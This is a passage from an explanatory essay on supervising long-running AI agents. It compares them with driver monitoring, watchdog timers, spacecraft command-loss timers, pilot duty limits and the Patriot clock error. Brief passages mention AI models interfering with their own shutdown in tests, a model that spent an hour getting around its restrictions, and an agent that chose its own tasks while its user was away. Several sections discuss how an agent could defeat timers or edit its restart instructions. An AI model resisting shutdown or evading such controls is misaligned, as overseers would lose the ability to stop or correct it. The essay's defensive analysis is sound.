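Tesla also planned to begin production of a car with no steering wheel or pedals in April 2026. That design solves the problem of the inattentive supervisor only if the car can drive itself, because no one inside can take over.

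### How people supervise agents

Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but Anthropic found that experienced users often waive this requirement. In those sessions, the 45-second median between stops is a poor measure of how often anyone checks on the agent, because a stop may only mean that the agent has finished.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Both trends fit Bainbridge's prediction that people stop checking a machine that works, but they fit equally well with staff having less to correct.

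People also seem to oversee agents less as tasks get harder. On Anthropic's service for software developers, humans were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on very simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as searching for unknown security flaws. Agents take more steps on complex tasks, and approving each one soon becomes impractical. These figures depend on how Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic often could not see what checks its customers carried out elsewhere.

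Experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than new ones, but most of the common reasons for interrupting were practical. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who steps in to say which database to use is checking the quality of the work and may not notice a security problem.

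### Does review keep pace with output?

Checking finished work should be easier than watching it happen, since the reviewer can choose when to read it and can take breaks. Software companies have long relied on this kind of review. A programmer submits a "pull request", a proposed change to the shared code, and a colleague reviews it before it goes in.

The best evidence on this question comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. They did so in ten months, and by then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

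| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages hide some of what happened, because the total was growing. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 39 drew a written comment from a human reviewer. By the end there were about 310, and 65 drew one. So the reviewers did more careful reviewing than before. But the number that no human reviewed at all rose from 11 to about 99. (This treats the shares and the volumes as starting from the same date, which is only roughly true.)

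The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer skimmed, since good code may need no comment. But careful reading takes time, and it would be surprising if reviewers had doubled the time they spent on silent approvals without spending any more on reviews with comments.

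This had no visible effect on quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository (a project's store of code) than to submit a new feature. Much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. There may also be damage that takes longer to appear. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects that nobody reverses, outages, and code that is hard to maintain.

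Reviewers were at least as strict with AI-written changes as with human ones. After the order to double output, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance. Reviewers seem to have scrutinised AI work when they looked at it, but there was too much for them to look at all of it.

The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and wanted them to produce more, so the strain on review was probably greater than at most firms in the same period. Other companies may come under similar strain. Anthropic says Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with the tool.

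### Is regular confirmation worth having?

A timer that stops an agent every few hours has a clear advantage over hoping that its owner will check on it. The agent stays paused until somebody acts, so an absent or sleeping user loses time. Pausing an agent is usually much easier than stopping a car at 70 mph in a busy lane, although it may leave the work in an awkward state.

Confirmation also makes a particular person responsible. If the log shows that Alice let the agent continue at 4 p.m., she has a reason to look before she clicks, and her employer knows whom to ask afterwards. According to Tesla's recall report, the driver is responsible for the car at all times. But this responsibility did not keep drivers' attention on the road, and NHTSA still treated the weak controls as a defect in the car. Making Alice responsible helps only if she has the time and information to check the agent.

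The vigilance research also supports confirmation. Mackworth found that people performed better with shorter spells and breaks, so a person who checks on an agent periodically should do better during each check than one who watches all day.

But each check has to last long enough for the user to understand what the agent is doing. If that takes as long as it took Bainbridge's plant operators, each confirmation would take 15 to 30 minutes. For one agent on a two-hour timer, that is an eighth to a quarter of the user's time. Someone running eight agents on two-hour timers would have a confirmation due every 15 minutes on average, and would spend the whole day confirming.

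In practice, supervisors asked to confirm that they are watching would click without checking. Requiring operators to keep a log was a classic way to make them pay attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Train crews in New South Wales similarly pressed a button every minute, without paying attention, until they crashed. Users who waive Claude Code's approvals don't check either, but they at least know it.

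Approving requests without checking them is also fairly reasonable from the user's side. If one request in 500 deserves a refusal, someone who has approved 400 harmless ones has correctly learned that the next is almost certainly harmless. People in the vigilance experiments adjusted in the same way, detecting fewer signals when signals were rare.

Adding artificial failures might keep people alert, but Bainbridge thought making the computer fail more often was a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. Training looks more promising. In several vigilance experiments, people who first practised with frequent signals later did better than others, even when signals became rare. Reviewers of agents' work could practise the same way on logs with many planted errors.

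Alternatively, the agent could ask for input only when it needs it. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These requests ask the user to make a decision, so users have more reason to read them than a prompt that appears every two hours regardless of what has happened. About 35% of Claude's stops offered the user a choice between approaches, and 11% asked for approval before an action.

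This depends on the agent recognising that it has a problem, which Tesla's software failed to do in the fog. An agent that is confidently wrong won't ask, and neither will one that is evading its restrictions. So a timer is still useful as a backstop, and it should probably go off rarely enough that people don't learn to dismiss it. How rarely is an open question, because none of the evidence here directly tests timed confirmations on AI agents.

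### Present, but not informed

Even a perfect driver monitor can confirm only that someone is looking at the road. That is very useful in a car, because most of what the driver needs to know is visible there. A driver who looks up and sees a parked fire engine ahead understands the danger at once.

Looking at an agent's screen is much less informative. The user might see that the agent is running tests and has 12 files left to change, but they would have to read the log to find out whether it misread the original instructions three hours ago or has since given itself access to something it shouldn't have. A camera could confirm that the user had the log open, but not that they understood any of it.

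In the programming example from Clark, Claude worked for 14 hours on a task that would take a person an estimated 80 to 680 hours. A two-hour timer would have divided that run into seven parts. At each confirmation, the user would have had to assess the equivalent of about 11 to 97 hours of human work before pressing a button to let it continue.

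## What does a watchdog timer detect, and what does it miss?

A watchdog timer does not depend on an attentive person. The small computers inside cars, pacemakers and spacecraft use one to recover from their own faults, often when nobody is near enough to press a button. The timer is a hardware counter that restarts the computer when it reaches zero, so the program has to keep setting it back to its starting value:

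```
The timer (hardware), every millisecond:
    subtract 1 from the counter
    if the counter is 0, restart the computer

The program (software), over and over:
    read the sensors
    calculate a response
    move the motor
    set the counter back to 2000
```

Suppose each pass through this program takes 300 milliseconds, so the counter never falls far below 1,700. Twelve seconds after start-up, the program sets the counter back. On the next pass it "hangs", stuck waiting for a reply from a sensor. Nothing sets the counter back now, so it reaches zero at 14 seconds and the computer restarts. The motor may have been running uncontrolled for most of those two seconds.

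Some timers count up instead and restart the computer when the counter overflows. The program must then keep resetting the timer before it overflows (Analog Devices, *Comparison of Internal and External Watchdog Timers*).

The failure of the Clementine spacecraft shows why the timer belongs in hardware. In May 1994 Clementine had finished mapping the Moon and was due to visit an asteroid. According to *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* (Ganssle, 2011), its computer hit an arithmetic error of a kind it had handled about 3,000 times before. The data it sent to Earth turned to nonsense and then froze. Controllers sent software commands to restart it for 20 minutes, without effect. A command that acted directly on the hardware finally worked, but by then the thrusters had burned nearly all the fuel and the spacecraft was spinning at 80 revolutions a minute, so it never went to the asteroid.

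Clementine had a time limit on its thrusters, but the designers had written it into the same software that hung, so the limit failed along with the program. The processor also had a built-in watchdog, which the project left unused over the lead software designer's objections. The software team thought a simple watchdog might not have caught this fault, so Ganssle is probably too confident in blaming the loss on the missing watchdog code.

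### What each refinement adds

A crashed program may still reset a simple timer by accident, because crashed programs often keep running. They jump to a random place in memory and carry out whatever instructions they find there. Ganssle once saw this happen with a gauge that measured hot steel using gamma rays. When its program crashed, the watchdog closed the shutter over the radioactive source. The program kept running and caused the watchdog to open the shutter again while the company's head of engineering had his head in the path of the beam.

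Some chips let a program reset the timer only by writing two particular values, one after the other. A windowed watchdog also restarts the computer if a reset comes too early, not just too late. One chip that Ganssle describes accepts resets only in the last quarter of the countdown. A crashed program will usually run too fast or too slowly to reset the timer within that window. Analog Devices points out that the early limit also catches a faulty clock that makes the whole processor run too fast.

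*Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, from In Compliance Magazine, presents the question-and-answer watchdog as the step after the windowed one. The watchdog sends the processor a question, usually a number, and the processor must calculate the matching answer and return it in time. A processor that can still send a regular pulse but can no longer calculate properly fails this test.

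All these designs can fail if the watchdog is part of the processor it monitors. An internal watchdog usually shares the processor's clock, so if the clock stops, the countdown never reaches zero. An external watchdog is a separate chip with its own clock. Ganssle suggests using a second, very simple processor that costs about 50 cents. Koopman (2010), an embedded-systems specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends keeping the internal watchdog running as well, because it responds quickly to ordinary hangs, while the slower external one catches the rarer faults that disable both the processor and its internal watchdog.

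Most modern devices also run many tasks at once, and one task can stop while the others continue. If any of the remaining tasks can reset the timer, the watchdog won't detect that one has stopped. Ganssle's solution is for each task to increase its own count every time it runs. A separate watchdog task checks all the counts at regular intervals, sets them back to zero, and resets the timer only if every count is within its expected range. A task that runs every 50 milliseconds should have a count of about 20 after one second. If the count is 3 or 400, the watchdog task doesn't reset the timer, and the computer restarts.

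The expected ranges come from running the finished product for a day or a week and recording what each task normally does. This works well for tasks that repeat steadily, but a task that runs once an hour looks the same as a dead one for most of that hour. Ganssle would leave such tasks out of the check or give them a limit of several hours.

### Mars Pathfinder

Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997. A few days later, soon after it started collecting weather data, its computer began restarting itself. *What really happened on Mars?* (Jones, 1997) described the fault, based on a talk by an executive of the company that made the spacecraft's operating system. Glenn Reeves, who had led the spacecraft's software team and had first-hand knowledge of the fault, then circulated a correction to Jones' readers. The two accounts agree on the main fault but differ on several details.

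The computer exchanged data with its instruments eight times a second. In each cycle of 125 milliseconds, one task scheduled the exchange and another distributed the results. Each of these two tasks checked that the other had finished. The failure, in Reeves' account, went as follows:

1. The weather task, which had low priority, took a lock on a shared list. A lock stops other tasks from using something until the holder releases it.
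2. Before the weather task could release the lock, tasks of medium priority took over the processor.
3. The distribution task, which had high priority, needed the same lock and had to wait.
4. The medium-priority tasks kept running, so the weather task could not finish and release the lock.
5. The scheduling task started the next cycle, found that the distribution task had not finished, and restarted the computer.

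Engineers call this "priority inversion" because an urgent task ends up waiting behind less urgent ones. Jones says a watchdog timer caught the fault, while Reeves describes a deadline check by another task, which is closer to the scheme in which every task must report. A simple countdown might have missed the fault, because the processor was busy and most of its tasks were running normally.

A restart cleared the jam but did not remove its cause, so the jam happened again. Each restart also postponed the rest of that day's planned activities until the next day. Jones wrote that every restart lost data, but Reeves said the spacecraft kept everything it had already collected.

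To find the cause, the engineers repeatedly ran the same activities on laboratory equipment on Earth while a tool logged what each task did. They reproduced the failure in less than 18 hours, and the log made the cause obvious. The operating system already had a remedy, "priority inheritance", which temporarily gives the task holding a lock the priority of the most urgent task waiting for it. The engineers tested the change extensively before sending it to Mars.

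They had seen the fault before the landing but could not reproduce it. According to Jones, they decided it was probably a hardware glitch. Reeves denied that they had dismissed it. He wrote that they gave it a lower priority than the landing software, partly because they knew the spacecraft would restart and recover. That was a sensible use of limited time, but it also shows how a good watchdog can make a fault easier to put off.

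Ganssle describes a more extreme case, in which customers complained that a product had become slow to respond. Its watchdog was restarting the processor up to several thousand times a second, and the product did not report the restarts.

### The Toyota dispute

In the Toyota case, engineers disagreed about whether a watchdog could detect the failure of an important task. Many drivers had reported unintended acceleration in their Toyotas. The cars had electronic throttles, in which a computer reads the position of the accelerator pedal and a motor opens the valve that lets air into the engine. NHTSA asked NASA to find out whether the electronics could be at fault.

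NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) examined more than 280,000 lines of code from the 2005 Toyota Camry and found no path through the software that would open the throttle without the driver. It concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers had described. But it cautioned that no reasonable amount of testing can prove that such complex software has no errors, and that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system". Public accounts of the result sounded firmer. The US Department of Transportation quoted a NASA engineer as saying that NASA had found no evidence of an electronic cause, and a panel reviewing Toyota gave the finding as its first reason for optimism in the *Toyota Quality Report*.

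In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard a lawsuit over a fatal 2007 crash involving a 2005 Camry. The plaintiffs blamed the throttle software, and Toyota blamed the driver. Koopman (2014), who testified for the plaintiffs, recounts that Toyota's lawyer suggested she had pumped the accelerator by mistake and reached the brake too late. The plaintiffs' other software expert, Michael Barr, had spent about 18 months reviewing Toyota's code with a team of engineers.

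Barr wrote in his trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, that the main processor ran 24 tasks and that its watchdog could never detect the death of most of them, because a timer interrupt reset the watchdog. A timer interrupt is a short routine that the hardware starts at regular intervals, whatever the other tasks are doing, so it could keep resetting the watchdog after an important task had stopped. The fault resembles the one at Hoxie, where an automatic horn kept resetting the train's alerter.

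Barr's slides list what happened when each of the 24 tasks stopped:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The watchdog restarted the computer | 1 |
| Another safety check or a mechanical effect cut the power or stalled the engine, in some cases only after the driver moved a pedal | 8 |
| At least one test in a car did not detect the loss | 15 |

Eight of the 15 undetected tasks each controlled the spark in a single cylinder, and losing one would presumably make the engine run roughly rather than race. Barr was most concerned about "Task X", which calculated how far to open the throttle and also contained most of the software's fail-safes. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reports that he called it the "kitchen-sink" task. In one test, a car set to cruise at 68 mph accelerated past 90 mph after Task X was stopped.

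NASA described the watchdog differently. It said the lowest-priority task reset the timer, so a missed reset would show that something was using up all the processor's time. Barr's version seems more likely to be right. His table includes an "idle task", normally the lowest-priority task in a system, and its death went undetected in at least one test. If that task had been responsible for resetting the watchdog, the computer should have restarted. Even NASA's version would have a large gap, because the death of any other task leaves the lowest-priority task more processor time to reset the timer.

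It is harder to establish whether this gap caused the crash. A second processor monitored the brake and was meant to cut the power if Task X had failed. Barr found that if the driver was already pressing the brake, even lightly, when Task X failed, this check did not act until the driver's foot came fully off the pedal. He argued that this probably happened in the crash, though he could not identify the specific defect with certainty. He complained that restarting the car erased the evidence. NASA had similarly noted that neither the car nor its diagnostic tools recorded what the software had been doing before such an event. Pathfinder's engineers could solve their case because they had such a record.

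The jury blamed the software. Cummings (2017), in *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict*, calls that the wrong verdict and Barr's theory of the accident technically flawed. He also argues that the experts' own code would fail the standards by which they criticised Toyota's. The three criticisms he answers there concern coding style and predicted failure rates, not the watchdog. According to Barr, Toyota's own expert had described the system as having several layers of protection.

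The argument about the watchdog is stronger than the argument about the crash because it doesn't depend on what the driver did. Some of the table's data come from tests by Toyota's own expert. The design also breaks the rule that every task must report to the watchdog.

### Command-loss timers

Spacecraft also carry a command-loss timer, which monitors the operators on Earth and restarts whenever the spacecraft receives a valid command. If none arrives for a set time, often several days, the spacecraft begins a stored routine. It may switch to a backup receiver, change antennas or turn back toward Earth, and then listen for a command in each configuration.

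The spacecraft cannot determine why it has stopped receiving commands. The controllers may have had nothing to send, or its receiver may have failed. The routine is designed for a failed receiver, because switching to a backup unnecessarily usually does little harm, while a spacecraft with a dead receiver and no such routine would be lost.

Dead-man controls and alerters also respond to a silent operator, but they stop the train, because a stationary train is fairly safe. Stopping everything would not help a spacecraft that has lost contact with Earth, so its designers decide in advance what it should do on its own. Reeves wrote that if Pathfinder's radio receiver had broken on landing, the spacecraft could have carried out a 60-day mission alone, including deploying its rover.

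An AI agent could have a similar routine for when its user doesn't answer. It might finish the file it is working on, write a short summary, give up its access to outside services and wait. GenericAgent, by contrast, began choosing its own tasks when its user was away. On a spacecraft, people write and test the routine beforehand, so they know what the spacecraft will do if it loses contact.

The source of the reset also matters. Only a valid command from Earth restarts a command-loss timer, and the spacecraft cannot produce one itself. The equivalent for an agent would be a message that only its user can send.

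### Hung agents, looping agents and wrong agents

A watchdog for an AI agent could detect the faults that engineers invented the device to catch. An agent may wait all night for a tool that will never reply, or repeat the same failing command hundreds of times. Whether the watchdog catches these faults depends on what resets it. If any output resets the timer, it will catch the waiting agent but not the looping one, which produces output constantly. To catch the loop, the timer would have to reset only on some sign of progress, such as a test that now passes.

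| Watchdog design | Version for an AI agent | Fault it could catch | Fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple countdown | Restart after ten minutes without an action | Agent waiting for a tool that never replies | Agent repeating one failed command |
| Windowed | Also stop the agent if its actions come too quickly | Rapid loop | Loop at a normal pace |
| Question-and-answer | The agent must answer a question about its instructions | Agent whose notes no longer contain the instructions | Agent that can recite the instructions while breaking them |
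| Every task reports | Each agent in a group must report a completed step | One stuck agent in a busy group | Whole group busy on the wrong job |
| External | Timer on a separate machine | Failure of the machine running the agent | Any agent that remains active |

Setting the limits is harder for agents than for embedded programs. A task in a car's engine computer does nearly the same thing thousands of times an hour, so engineers can measure its normal range. An agent might take 500 actions in one hour and spend the next waiting for one long calculation. A ten-minute countdown would needlessly interrupt that calculation, but limits loose enough to let it finish would miss more faults.

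No choice of limits solves the problem in the last column. Ganssle writes that an ordinary watchdog shows that the code is running, and a windowed one shows that it is running with roughly the right timing. Neither detects a program that runs normally on corrupt data, unless the data disrupts its timing. The OpenAI model that spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions was active throughout and making progress of a kind, so it would probably have passed every test in the table.

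Engineers need an independent definition of correct behavior to detect that a program is wrong. For embedded programs, Ganssle recommends checking that values are reasonable before using them. For an agent, the equivalent might be a test of the code it writes. Like the limits in positive train control, such a test covers only what somebody thought to specify.

### What a restart clears

Restarting works well for embedded computers because most of their errors are in temporary memory, which the restart wipes. The program then begins again from a known state. Ganssle warns that restarting only the processor can leave motors and other connected devices in whatever state the crashed program put them, so the hardware should restart them too.

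A watchdog reset does not clear errors in permanent memory. Ganssle mentions a digital camera that its maker had to recall because, if the user switched it off in a certain mode, it could never be switched on again. The software had written faulty information to permanent memory, so the camera crashed in the same way every time someone tried to start it.

An agent on a long task keeps much of what it needs in permanent storage, so a restart doesn't clear its files, sent messages or notes. If the agent wrongly noted that the customer had approved deleting some records, a restarted agent will read the note and act on it. But deleting the notes may leave the agent unaware that it has already emailed the customer, so it may do so again. It may also find work left half-finished.

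Repeated restarts can also turn one mistake into many. *Watchdog Timers* (Murphy and Barr, 2001) suggests counting restarts and giving up after a fixed number, because broken hardware could make a system restart endlessly. The same rule would suit agents. After the second or third restart, the cause is probably something a restart doesn't clear, and a person should look at the log before the agent tries again.

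### A program with no stake in the timer

Ganssle tells designers to "assume runaway code runs under the guidance of a malevolent deity". This is good advice, but engineers assumed that a crashed program would reset the timer only by accident, so their refinements make that unlikely. For example, if a crashed program writes random bytes, the chance that any given pair of consecutive bytes matches the two values a chip requires is 1 in 65,536 (256 × 256).

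An AI agent can read the instructions for the timer, so such odds offer no protection against an agent that could better achieve its goal by continuing to run. Even an agent that doesn't value its own survival might defeat the timer to finish its task. In tests, some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown. These tests don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but they are reason enough not to rely on an agent's cooperation.

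This adds to the case for a timer outside the agent's reach. Telling an agent to stop after two hours puts the limit inside the program it is meant to control, as Clementine's designers did with the thrusters. A timer program on the same computer is better, but an agent with broad permissions may be able to change it. A timer is safest on a separate machine, under an account the agent cannot use. When time runs out, it should cut off something the agent needs, such as computing power or access to other services, without relying on the agent to do anything.

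The restart needs protection too. Ganssle describes a family of chips that let a program write the watchdog's settings only once, so that a crashed program could not change them later. But a crashed program could still change the address from which the computer restarted, which largely defeated the purpose. An agent that cannot change its timer but can edit the instructions it restarts with has a similar loophole.

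Engineers also often switch off a watchdog while debugging, because pausing the program to inspect it would trigger a restart. Ganssle recommends a small removable connector that disables the watchdog only while plugged in, so forgetting or losing it leaves the protection on. Developers of AI agents will also want to turn off a timer during long experiments. If they have to request each exemption, and it ends automatically with the experiment, nobody has to remember to turn the timer back on.

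## Why are pilots' hours limited, and do machines get worse with running time?

A watchdog timer lets a healthy program run indefinitely, but a duty limit applies even to people who are working well. Airline pilots have some of the most detailed duty limits.

In the United States, Part 117 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations limits pilots' hours. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explained its reasons for the rules in *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), and they took effect in January 2014. They limit both flight time, which is time at the controls, and the longer "flight duty period", which runs from when a pilot has to report for work that includes a flight until the aircraft parks after the last flight. The duty period therefore includes time spent waiting at the airport between flights.

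With the minimum crew, usually two pilots, flight time may not exceed nine hours if the pilots report between 05:00 and 19:59, or eight hours if they report at night. The duty period may last between 9 and 14 hours, depending on when it starts and how many flights it includes. These are some of the limits in eCFR's *Table B to Part 117*, from the government's online edition of the regulations, as it stood in June 2026:

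| Start of duty | 1 flight | 4 flights | 7 or more flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–03:59 | 9 hours | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| 05:00–05:59 | 12 hours | 12 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 07:00–11:59 | 14 hours | 13 hours | 11.5 hours |
| 13:00–16:59 | 12 hours | 12 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 22:00–22:59 | 11 hours | 10 hours | 9 hours |

The start time is measured in the time zone the pilot's body has adjusted to. A pilot who has not adjusted to local time uses the previous zone's time and is allowed half an hour less.

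### A day under the rules

Suppose two pilots report at 06:30 for four short flights. The duty limit for that start time is 12 hours, so the airline must schedule the last flight to park by 18:30, with no more than nine hours of flying. A fifth flight would lower the duty limit to 11.5 hours. If the pilots reported at 22:30 for the same four flights, the limits would be ten hours of duty and eight of flying.

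The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight and Duty Limitations and Rest Requirements* (2022) also allows for unexpected delays. If a storm delays the last take-off, the captain and the airline may together extend the duty period by up to two hours, to 20:30 in this example. If the delay comes after take-off, they may extend it for as long as it takes to land safely. They may extend it by more than 30 minutes only once before the pilots' next long break, and the airline must report any such extension to the FAA within ten days. The limit therefore never requires pilots to stop working in the air, which would be far more dangerous than continuing tired.

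Before the next duty period, each pilot must have ten consecutive hours of rest, including a chance for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep. If the pilots in the example finish work at 18:30, they can report again at 04:30, but a duty period of four flights starting that early is limited to ten hours. A pilot may work no more than 60 hours of flight duty in any seven days, which five 12-hour days would use up. Pilots may also fly no more than 100 hours in any 28 days and 1,000 hours in a year.

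Pilots must declare before each flight that they are fit for duty, and if a pilot reports being too tired, the airline may not let them continue. But feeling fine does not entitle a pilot to work past the limit, because tired people are poor judges of their own tiredness.

Larger crews can work longer because the pilots take turns to sleep. For a single long flight with a duty period starting at 08:00, the limits are as follows:

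| Crew | Where pilots can sleep | Maximum flying | Maximum duty period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pilots | No provision needed | 9 hours | 14 hours |
| 3 pilots | Flat bunk away from the cabin | 13 hours | 17 hours |
| 4 pilots | Flat bunk away from the cabin | 17 hours | 19 hours |

The limit on a four-pilot crew's duty period falls from 19 hours to 15.5 if the pilots have only a reclining seat to sleep in. The pilot who lands the aircraft must also have two consecutive hours available for rest in the second half of the duty period.

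### The evidence about tired pilots

The FAA distinguishes three kinds of fatigue. Transient fatigue comes from a long day or a night with very little sleep, and the daily limits address it. Cumulative fatigue builds up over several days of slightly too little sleep, which is the reason for the weekly and monthly limits. Circadian fatigue comes from the body clock and is worst between about 2 a.m. and 6 a.m., so duty periods that run through those hours must be shorter. Duty periods with more flights must also be shorter, because take-offs and landings are the most demanding and dangerous parts of the job.

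The FAA relied on a review of accident studies by Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker (2003) to assess the risk of long hours. Accident risk rose steeply after eight or nine hours at work and was more than twice as high in the 12th hour as in the eighth. Studies of truck drivers also found a steady but gentler rise.

The FAA also cited a study by Jeffrey Goode from the same year. Goode found that duty periods of 10 to 12 hours were 1.7 times as common among pilots who had accidents as among pilots in general, and that those of 13 hours or more were over five and a half times as common.

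This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hours on duty. A pilot in the 13th hour has also been awake for a long time and may be working at night, and either could cause some of the extra accidents. But the rules restrict all of these together, so the FAA did not need to know exactly how much each mattered. The case against the old rules was strong anyway, because they let charter airlines schedule two pilots for 16 hours of duty at any time of day, and larger crews for 30 hours.

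### The Colgan crash

The usual explanation for the new rules is the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 near Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009, which killed 50 people. AviationPros' *FAA Issues Final Rule on Pilot Fatigue* reports that the Department of Transportation made pilot fatigue a top priority in the safety campaign that followed. In June 2009 the FAA set up a committee of pilots, airlines and scientists, and in August 2010 Congress gave the agency a year to finish rules limiting pilots' hours.

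But the NTSB did not name fatigue as a cause of the crash, as the FAA noted in a footnote, though the board did recommend action on fatigue. The crash therefore explains the timing of the rules better than their content. A crash at Kirksville, Missouri, in October 2004 is better evidence of the danger of fatigue. The pilots and 11 of the 13 passengers died when the aircraft struck trees on its approach to the runway. The NTSB concluded that fatigue had probably affected the pilots, who had started early after a poor chance to rest overnight and had worked a long day with many flights. The board had been making recommendations about fatigue in aviation since 1972.

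### Why cargo pilots are exempt

Part 117 is mandatory only for passenger flights. Cargo airlines can follow it or stay under the older rules, which would let a two-pilot crew start a 16-hour duty period at 1 a.m. A passenger crew starting then would be limited to nine hours.

The FAA exempted cargo flights because of cost, and did not claim that cargo pilots tire more slowly. It had originally proposed to include cargo pilots because the causes of fatigue are universal, and the NTSB supported a single standard for the same reason. The FAA estimated that covering cargo flights would cost $306 million, while preventing one fatal cargo crash would be worth $20 million to $33 million, since few people are on board. On those figures, the rules would have had to prevent roughly 9 to 15 fatal cargo crashes to pay for themselves.

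Even for passenger flights, the FAA's main estimate put the benefits over ten years at $376 million, slightly less than the $390 million cost. The FAA argued that benefits it had not quantified made up the shortfall. Its high estimate put the benefits at $716 million.

The exemption is hard on cargo pilots, whose lives matter as much as anyone else's, but a limit that depends on the possible harm makes sense for AI agents. An agent that can move money or change a hospital's records should run unattended for less time than one that drafts summaries for its user to read, even if both make mistakes at the same rate.

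### Limits for the crew, not the autopilot

Part 117 limits pilots' hours because people get tired. It sets no limit for the autopilot, on the assumption that its performance doesn't decline with running time. On a long flight, the autopilot may do most of the flying while four pilots rotate, and after landing a fresh crew can take the same aircraft out again.

Airlines and manufacturers have an interest in reducing the number of pilots on each flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been studying two ways to do it. In extended minimum crew operations (eMCOs), one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations (SiPOs), one pilot would fly alone for the whole flight. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the risks of both for the agency in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*.

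AINonline's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that researchers could not sufficiently show that one pilot would be as safe as two in today's cockpits. EASA will need further research and new cockpit technology before it can recommend going ahead. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, reports a similar conclusion for extended minimum crews. It lists workload, fatigue, security and the chance that the lone pilot becomes incapacitated among the main risks. The federation represents people whose jobs are at stake, but it quotes EASA's report accurately enough that the conclusion does not depend on its opinion.

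A resting colleague is also a weaker backup than an alert one. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025), part of EASA's project, covers fatigue, boredom and how long people remain groggy after waking. A pilot who has just woken to an alarm has the same trouble taking over as Bainbridge's factory operators.

The researchers found too little evidence that flying with one pilot is safe enough, though they did not find that it is dangerous. EASA treats that lack of evidence as a reason to wait. Users of AI agents, by contrast, have generally let them run alone without anyone first showing that this is as safe as supervising them.

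### The Patriot clock

Some machines do get worse the longer they run, and engineers can sometimes calculate by how much. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. An American Patriot battery, a radar and interceptor missile system, was defending the nearby air base but never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

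When a Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer uses its speed and the time to predict where it will be next. The system then looks only in that area, called the range gate. The clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, so the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds.

In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, just as a third is in decimal (0.333...). The Patriot's registers, the slots that hold numbers during a calculation, had only 24 bits, so the computer cut the fraction short. GAO's figures fit a register that keeps 23 binary digits after the point:

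```
0.1 × 2^23 = 838,860.8, of which the register keeps 838,860
Time lost per count:    0.8 ÷ 2^23 = about 0.0000000954 seconds
Counts in 100 hours:    100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
Error after 100 hours:  3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 = about 0.343 seconds
```

A third of a second matters a great deal when the target is a Scud. GAO calculated how far the range gate would shift:

| Hours running | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
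|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 48 | 0.1648 seconds | 330 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

The distances imply a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 mph that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the last figure would be about 575 metres, which is still far too large a shift for a Patriot to track the missile. A Patriot would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by about half its width, after about 20 hours of running, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

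### A warning without a number

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach the critical 50% after 20 hours (8 × 50 ÷ 20). According to GAO, Army officials did not use the data to work this out.

The officials thought the Israeli case was unusual because the Patriot was designed to move often and run for only a few hours in one place, and they assumed that other users still ran it that way. They released a software correction on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but they did not say how long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

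A Patriot crew that knew how many hours the system could safely run could have protected itself by restarting in time. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so restarting every eight hours would have taken the system offline for at most four and a half minutes a day. The six batteries at Dhahran might have taken turns restarting. A crew that has heard only of "very long" runs must decide whether to switch off its defences during a war without knowing whether the danger begins after ten hours or after a month.

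The Army learned of the problem from Israeli commanders, who had fitted their Patriots with external data recorders. American commanders had recorders too but did not use them, fearing they might cause an unexpected shutdown. Setting a sensible limit on running time requires a record of how performance changes over a long run.

### The Boeing 787 counter

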